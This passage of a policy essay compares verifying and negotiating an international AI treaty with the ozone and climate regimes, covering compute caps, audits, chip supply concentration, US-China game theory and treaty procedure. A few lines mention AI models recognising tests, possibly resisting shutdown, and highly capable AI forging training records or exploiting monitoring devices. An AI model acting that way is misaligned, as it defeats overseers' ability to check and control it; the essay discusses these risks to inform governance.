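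Regulators addressed the problem in cars by measuring emissions in normal use. They could monitor AI models in use too, but they would see dangerous behaviour only after it had happened. Volkswagen's engineers had also written the deceptive instructions into the code, where investigators could find them. But an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and researchers can't yet interpret its billions of parameters well enough to rule this out.

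A shutdown requirement has a physical part and a behavioural part. Inspectors could already confirm that a data centre has a switch, that staff know how to use it, and that cutting the power stops the model on those machines. Checking whether a model would try to prevent staff from using the switch involves all the difficulties above, because it means predicting the model's behaviour. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it to remove a required feature, then run it where no inspector will look.

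### Process rules and audits

Following a process rule creates records that an auditor can check. If a rule required developers to test every frontier model before release, an auditor could examine the test records and their dates, interview the testers and repeat a few of the tests. The auditor could also confirm that the company tested the model it released by comparing hashes, which are short codes that software calculates from a file. Any change to a file produces a different hash, so if the tested and released models have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical.

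ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an American proposal, would require companies to file confidential quarterly reports with the federal government on the automation of AI research, using measures that auditors could check. The reports would also cover how far people still oversee the automated work. Companies would have to disclose any important change within four business days. A treaty could use the same method, although states would have to decide how much to share with rivals.

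Outside auditing of AI companies is still at an early stage. In January 2026, AVERI, an institute founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four levels of assurance. The highest is meant to be reliable enough for an international treaty. It would require much more access than companies usually give outside testers, who often see a model only shortly before its release.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that the development process can be verified. This seems right for a company that has declared its work and lets auditors in. Large projects produce computer logs, invoices, messages and witnesses, so it is hard to keep a false record consistent with all of them.

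But an audit mostly establishes that a company followed the prescribed steps, and a company can follow them badly. Auditors can also miss large frauds, as they did at Wirecard, a German payments company that passed its audits for years before €1.9 billion was found to be missing in 2020. For AI, the more ambitious rule would require a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers only an initial sketch of how to verify that all frontier developers have made one. An auditor can confirm that the document exists, but judging whether its argument is sound has the same weaknesses as testing.

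### What governments could verify now

Limits on AI are easier to verify than limits on emissions in one respect, because there are fewer sites to inspect. Carbon dioxide comes from more than a billion vehicles, along with boilers, power stations and cleared forests, so inspectors could visit only a tiny share of the sources. A training run near today's frontier needs tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power, usually at a few sites. Inspectors could realistically visit all of those sites if the host governments agreed.

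Secret AI development would be harder to detect than secret CFC-11 production. The CFC-11 escaped into air that other countries could sample. A hidden data centre gives off heat and uses power, but so do many legal businesses. Inspectors would also have to find AI violations sooner. The five-year delay in the CFC-11 case probably did limited lasting damage to the ozone layer, because emissions fell back to roughly their earlier level once governments acted. If inspectors discover a forbidden model five years after someone trained it, there may be copies in dozens of countries.

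| Constraint | Possible now, with access | Needs new technology or methods | May stay uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Finding the largest data centres and counting the chips in declared ones | Confirming what the chips compute without revealing secrets | Slow runs on small, hidden clusters |
| Limit on training data | Examining the data a company hands over | Proving that the model came from that data alone | Retraining of public models on private machines |
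| Limit on capabilities | Showing that a known model has a barred ability | Tests that a model cannot recognise | Showing that a model has no barred ability at all |
| Required shutdown | Checking switches, procedures and drills | Good evidence that a model will not resist | Altered copies outside declared sites |
| Process rule | Confirming that a company tested the model it released | Continuous monitoring that rivals trust | Projects that nobody declares |

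The first column is enough for a modest treaty. Its members could declare their large data centres and let inspectors count the chips and audit the tests that developers run before release. They could also enforce a high compute cap fairly well until better training methods made it obsolete. A cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP would need most of the second column to work.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) considered three ways to govern AI: preventing its spread, verifying what states do with it, and giving one international body a monopoly. They judged it too soon to tell which was most feasible. The studies published in 2025 describe verification mechanisms in much more detail, but that judgement still seems fair until someone has built these mechanisms and let experts try to cheat them.

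More capable AI could also make cheating easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that withstands highly capable AI working against it. Such a system might forge training records or find flaws in a monitoring device's software. An inspector's count of the chips in a locked building is harder to defeat that way than a report sent by the chips themselves, which is a reason to keep human inspectors even after the electronic methods are ready.

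## How many must agree, and how fast

A treaty on frontier AI would need far fewer governments than a climate treaty, because companies in two countries build almost all of the leading models. But those governments would need to agree much sooner. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first scientific warning about CFCs, and few people who work on AI expect to have that long.

### How concentrated the producers are

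In the mid-1980s, DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and factories in the United States and the European Community together made roughly three-quarters.

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but a few states account for most of them. China emits almost a third of the world's fossil carbon dioxide and the United States about an eighth. Together with India, the European Union and Russia, they emit a little under two-thirds. InfluenceMap, the think tank that runs the Carbon Majors database, traces half of 2023's fossil emissions to the products of 36 companies. Most of those companies are state-owned, so a government that limited their output would often cut its own revenue.

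Frontier AI is more concentrated than either. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. It puts the American share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. The Chinese share is less certain because owners do not disclose every cluster. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which measures computing power by electricity use and uses data on chip ownership, gives China about 11%.

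Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent much of it out, and Epoch AI adds that the top developers leave a lot of the world's AI computing power unused. A new competitor with enough money could therefore rent what it needed.

The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The UN panel finds that one company has at least 80% of the world market at each of several steps in the supply chain: ASML of the Netherlands in the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan in chip manufacturing, and Nvidia of the United States in chip design. Stanford HAI (2026) puts Nvidia's share lower, at just over 60% of installed computing power, because Google and Amazon also design chips for their own use. TSMC makes almost all of Google's and Amazon's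 chips too.

| | CFCs, mid-1980s | Fossil carbon dioxide, mid-2020s | AI computing power, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two largest states or blocs | About 75% (United States and European Community) | About 45% (China and United States) | About 90% of the largest known clusters (United States and China) |
| Largest companies | DuPont, about 25% | 36 companies, 50% | Five companies, 71% |
| Input that few can supply | None | None | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |

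### Fewer negotiators, stronger vetoes

When few actors are involved, each can watch the others more easily and gets back a larger share of the benefit of its own restraint. Suppose restraint costs a state $30 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm that would otherwise fall equally on every state involved. With ten states, the one that holds back recovers only $10 billion, less than it spent. With two, it recovers $50 billion and would hold back even if the other did not. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). It leaves out any advantage that a rival gains in the meantime, which for AI could be the largest factor.

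Unanimous agreement is also more likely when fewer governments must agree. If each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, two will both agree 64% of the time, while ten will all agree about 11% of the time.

However, neither the United States nor China can be replaced. A climate treaty that loses a state with 4% of emissions still covers the other 96%, but a limit on frontier AI that loses either country covers only one side of the main rivalry, and that side would probably leave too. Each can therefore demand major concessions for joining, as Russia did before it ratified Kyoto.

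In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will refuse any deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. He concludes that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling", or holding China back, to encourage a mutual deal. Whether a limit keeps China behind depends on its form. Halving both countries' computing power would leave the American advantage at about five to one, while applying the same cap to each model would let China build any model the United States could. China would presumably prefer the cap, and many Americans would object to it for the same reason.

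The states that supply chips and chipmaking machines have weaker vetoes. A treaty that withheld chips from outsiders would fail if the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea kept selling to them. But these states depend on the United States for security and for some of the technology they use. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China.

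### How long the numbers stay small

The number of developers who matter today does not reliably predict how many will matter when a treaty takes effect. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models matched the best closed models about three months later on average. Other estimates are longer, but still in months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and a month later it was the leading open-weight model on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

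According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a developer that has published a model's files has almost no power to prevent misuse, because others can retrain the model for malicious purposes. A treaty that restricted only the three or four leading companies would then delay a dangerous capability by just a few months. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American companies could not solve this problem by agreeing among themselves.

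Training also gets cheaper. If efficiency triples each year, as assumed earlier, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today will cost about $37 million in three years. Many companies and governments that nobody would invite to the negotiations today could afford that. A treaty among a few states could slow the spread of such models by restricting chips and the release of model files, but it would have to start before they had spread far.

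### Total effort and single actors

The number of states that must agree also depends on how their actions combine. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorts global problems partly in this way:

- Some depend on everyone's total effort. Warming follows the sum of all emissions, so a large cut in one country can make up for a small one in another.
- Some depend on the weakest effort. Smallpox could return to every country as long as it survived in one, and extra vaccination in Sweden could not make up for too little in Somalia, which had the last natural case in 1977.
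- Some depend on the best single effort. If one state deflects an asteroid, nobody else has to.

People often treat an uncontrolled AI system as a weakest-effort problem because careful developers cannot make up for a reckless one, as in the earlier example of ten developers. But this is true only when developers differ a lot. If their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is:

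1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

When every developer's risk is small, the combined risk is almost the sum of the individual risks. Five developers with a 1% risk each have a combined risk of 4.9%, and an improvement at any of them helps about equally, as with emissions cuts. If a sixth developer has a risk of 30%, the combined risk rises to about 33%. Halving the risk at all of the first five then lowers the total only to 32%, while halving it at the sixth lowers the total to 19%. Frontier AI is therefore a total-effort problem while developers are similarly careful, but it becomes a weakest-link problem once one of them is much less careful than the rest.

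Weakest-link problems are in some ways easier to solve. Once every other country had eliminated smallpox, the last one had good reason to do the same, and richer countries had good reason to pay for it. Careful AI developers might likewise do more for their own safety by giving a careless rival their testing methods than by improving their own tests. But a developer that skips safety work may get ahead, so it may not want the help, whereas no government gained power over its neighbours by keeping smallpox.

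Climate policy has its own single-actor problem in solar geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth, and one large state could probably afford to do it alone, but every country would feel the effects. Governments have made little progress on rules for it. Switzerland and its supporters brought proposals to the UN Environment Assembly in 2019 and 2024, mainly for experts to study the subject, and withdrew them both times.

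### Would the United States and China gain from restraint?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for the United States and China individually, as well as for the world as a whole.

Whether this is right depends on which game the two are playing. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares their position to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer half a stag to a rabbit, so neither has a reason to leave as long as the other stays. But either might leave for fear that the other will.

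The table below shows the AI version with invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is the United States' payoff, and the second is China's.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China holding back. Restraint is worth 4*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two-thirds, so a government that thought its rival was only slightly more likely than not to keep its word would still race. Wagman (2026) similarly argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. She thinks a pact could supply this confidence through agreed warning signs and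 enforceable brakes, even if the two governments never trusted each other.

Even imperfect inspection can lower the confidence that each side needs, as long as it catches cheating quickly. A cheat who was caught early would have little time to build a lead, so racing against a partner who held back might be worth 2.2 instead of 3. The partner could resume development sooner, so it might get 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be better whenever *p* was above about 36%.

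The strongest disagreement is about the payoff from racing alone. If a lead is worth 5 instead of 3, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race although both would prefer mutual restraint.

Many people in Washington think a lead is worth at least that much. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) start from AI's potential to greatly amplify a state's power in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The fear behind this view, which an article in Lawfare describes and then rejects, is that the loser of the race will be dominated at best, and at worst destroyed in a one-sided war. Some also see a lead as good for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a comfortable American lead would leave time to slow down at the most dangerous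 stage, while a lead of a couple of months would not.

How much risk would justify racing? Suppose a lead is worth 10, mutual restraint is worth 6, a disaster costs 100, and racing alone brings a disaster with probability *q*. Racing is better if:

10(1 − *q*) − 100*q* > 6

This holds when *q* is below about 3.6%. If the lead is worth only 7, racing makes sense only when *q* is below about 0.9%. Whether restraint is rational for each state therefore depends on how large the danger is. Two officials could accept this reasoning and still disagree if one put the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, and nobody can currently show which of them is right.

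The article in Lawfare replies that the closer a race for powerful military technology is, the more sense a truce makes. Cooperation could let both countries reach transformative AI at about the same time and keep the present balance of power. This argument is persuasive for models, where Chinese developers are months behind, but less so for computing power, where the United States is far ahead and may expect the gap in models to widen. Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker if the lead is short, because a few months give little time for safety work. A government that won the race by moving fast also might not choose to use its lead to slow down.

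### How fast the problems moved

Governments dealt with ozone unusually quickly and were still slow by the standards of AI.

| Step | Ozone | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 1974: two chemists propose that CFCs destroy ozone | 1988: the UN endorses a new climate science panel | 2023: governments at a summit in Britain warn of possibly catastrophic harm |
| Framework treaty | 1985 | 1992 | 2024: Council of Europe convention, not yet in force |
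| First treaty with specific limits | 1987 | 1997 | None |
| Those limits take effect | 1989 | 2005 | None |

The Paris Agreement came 23 years after the climate convention of 1992. The starting dates are partly a matter of choice, since scientists had warned of warming long before 1988 and of dangerous AI long before 2023. Earlier dates would make climate diplomacy look slower and would do little to support the claim that AI diplomacy is on schedule.

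The Remote Labor Index is one useful measure of how fast AI is improving. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as design and architecture. Evaluators judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, more than sixteen times as many, as Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. It still failed on most of the projects, and skill at freelance work is not in itself dangerous. But the result shows how much AI can change in 13 months, a period in which governments might arrange two or three meetings.

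The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Negotiators took 30 months to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol. At these rates, if leading systems could complete one-hour tasks at the start of such a negotiation, those available at the end could complete tasks of 20 to 180 hours. A limit that delegates drafted in the first session could be badly out of date by the time they signed it.

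Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario "AI 2027", wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. Its forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. He also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert.

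The Kyoto Protocol entered into force in 2005, just under ten years after talks began. If governments opened talks on an AI treaty now and took as long, it would take effect in late 2036. That would be about nine years too late on the AI Futures Project's view. On Erdil's median forecast, it would leave about three years to spare, but few governments would accept a one-in-five chance of being eight years late if they could avoid it. Both forecasts therefore give governments reason to hurry, and they differ mainly on whether hurrying could be enough.

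### Scientific advice that keeps up

Governments need scientists to tell them what to limit, and the main model for this is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In each cycle it produces three large reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways to cut emissions, followed by a shorter synthesis. Scientists write the reports, but Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024) explains that governments decide to commission them and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Delegates have had whole sections deleted.

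This procedure is slow, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute it later. Bill Hare of Climate Analytics argues in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that the IPCC's last set of reports was crucial to the first global stocktake under the Paris Agreement, because IPCC authors took part in the workshops and could answer governments that disputed the findings.

The same power lets governments delay the process. They took seven months to agree a timetable for the IPCC's first reports and 23 months for the sixth set. The seventh cycle began in July 2023 and still has no timetable for its three main reports after 41 months. Governments disagree about whether all three should be finished before the second stocktake ends in November 2028. Many European governments and small island states want them all by then, while India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia want at least one later.

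At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, governments failed to agree for the sixth time, and the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained. Two would deliver every report by October 2028, and the others would leave one or two until 2029. The meeting also ended without a budget, which Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes as a "serious funding crisis".

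Delegates met again online and agreed a budget for 2027 on 4 December, but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had earlier said reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments settled the dates by the end of 2026. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the work on physical science, said the IPCC could continue, but "under very difficult conditions".

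Countries that want more time have a reasonable argument. Their researchers publish less easily in the journals that the IPCC relies on, and their officials have fewer staff to review thousands of pages. Kari de Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that these concerns were legitimate and that there was also clear obstruction. A fixed rule on publication dates would have prevented much of the dispute, since nobody could have gained by arguing about the calendar.

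Governments do not approve what the UN's scientific panel on AI publishes. Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity. They first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report four months later, on 1 July. The panel must report every year and can issue short briefs in between.

Tony Oweke, who represented a group of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the drawbacks of the panel's independence from governments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some connection to the panel, but richer countries firmly opposed any channel for influence. The resulting founding resolution was vague and did not settle how the panel would make its rules. Governments may find it easier to ignore a report they had no part in. The panel's independence from companies is also uncertain,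 since four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

For AI, the trade seems worth making. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, and an assessment of frontier AI that took that long would describe systems nobody used any more. Even a yearly report will be hard to keep current. The panel's next report is due for the UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, ten months after the first. At the rates the panel cites, the length of tasks that AI can complete will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in those ten months.

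The panel warns of an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. Developers control much of this evidence because they design most of the safety tests for their own models and decide which results to show. The most convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk would also come too late, since it would be the catastrophe itself. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, said science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

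The ozone negotiators responded to the dilemma by agreeing on moderate cuts, requiring regular scientific assessments, and tightening the limits as the evidence became stronger. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. Aircraft flying through the hole collected the decisive measurements that same month. The negotiators' approach was better than using the dilemma to justify almost any restriction, as some people would because it seems to excuse them from producing evidence.

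AI negotiators could go further and agree on the response before they have the evidence. The treaty would name a test result, such as a model completing a realistic attack on a power grid without human help, and every member would have to stop training larger models within a set number of days of the first such result. Wagman's warning signs would work this way. Governments may find it easier to accept a restriction they hope will never apply. They would also have to make sure that no member could avoid the restriction by not running the test.

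The UN's political track is moving more slowly. The first Dialogue's chairs reported that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), their successors must seek "common understandings" on priority areas before a UN review in September 2027. Reaching these would give governments an agreed set of topics to discuss.

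### Ways to make a treaty faster

Delays arise while governments negotiate a treaty, while they ratify it, and whenever they need to change its rules. Diplomats have found a way to shorten each one.

#### Changing the rules by default

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten its limits without a new round of ratification. Shipping treaties go further by treating silence as consent. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it took effect. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to adopt a new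 security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it took effect 19 months later.

An AI treaty could copy the procedure, but the threshold for objections would be contentious. If negotiators replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could block any change alone, but China could not. Giving each country a veto would be fairer to both but would bring back much of the delay.

Negotiators could also write the changes into the treaty from the start. A compute cap might fall every January by a set percentage unless the parties voted to keep it unchanged. A state that wanted looser rules would then have to win a vote, whereas under an ordinary treaty it gains by prolonging the talks. But negotiators would have to base the percentage on a forecast of how fast training methods will improve. If the methods improved more slowly than expected, the cap would soon prohibit harmless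 models, and members might leave rather than wait for a correction.

#### Applying a treaty before it is in force

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait for ratifications. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade applied it provisionally for 47 years, from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. In September 2013 Syria agreed to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention at once instead of waiting the usual 30 days, because the United States was threatening air strikes.

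A treaty can legally bind a state that applies it provisionally, even before ratification. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but in 2014 arbitrators ordered it to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, on the grounds that it had been applying the treaty provisionally. Russia fought the award for years, and other governments have since been more careful about clauses on provisional application.

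Provisional application would let the United States and China declare their data centres and admit inspectors within weeks of signing. Either could also stop just as quickly, since a state can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty. Provisional application therefore suits inspections and reporting better than a long halt in development, for which each side would want a firmer commitment. If a US president acted without the Senate, the next president could also reverse the decision.

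#### Starting with a few states

American, British and Soviet negotiators completed the partial nuclear test ban treaty in less than two weeks in Moscow in July 1963. It took effect that October, and more than 100 other states had signed it by then or soon afterwards. The negotiators could finish so quickly partly because their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and had drafts ready. Writing the text of an AI treaty in advance, as Perlo proposes, would provide the same advantage.

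An AI agreement could begin with the United States, China, and the states that supply chips and chipmaking machines. These governments could first agree on the limit and the inspections, then open the treaty to all countries. Other countries would resent being handed a finished text, and some would ask for changes or money before they signed. But they could hardly negotiate a meaningful limit on frontier AI without the two states that have most of it.

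The test ban also shows that an agreement among a small group can fail to bind countries that matter. France and China refused to sign. China exploded its first nuclear bomb above ground 14 months after the ban was signed, and continued testing there until 1980. In AI, the next entrants could arrive even sooner, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. The founding members would need to control the chip supply from the first day and have an offer ready for the countries most likely to build frontier models next.
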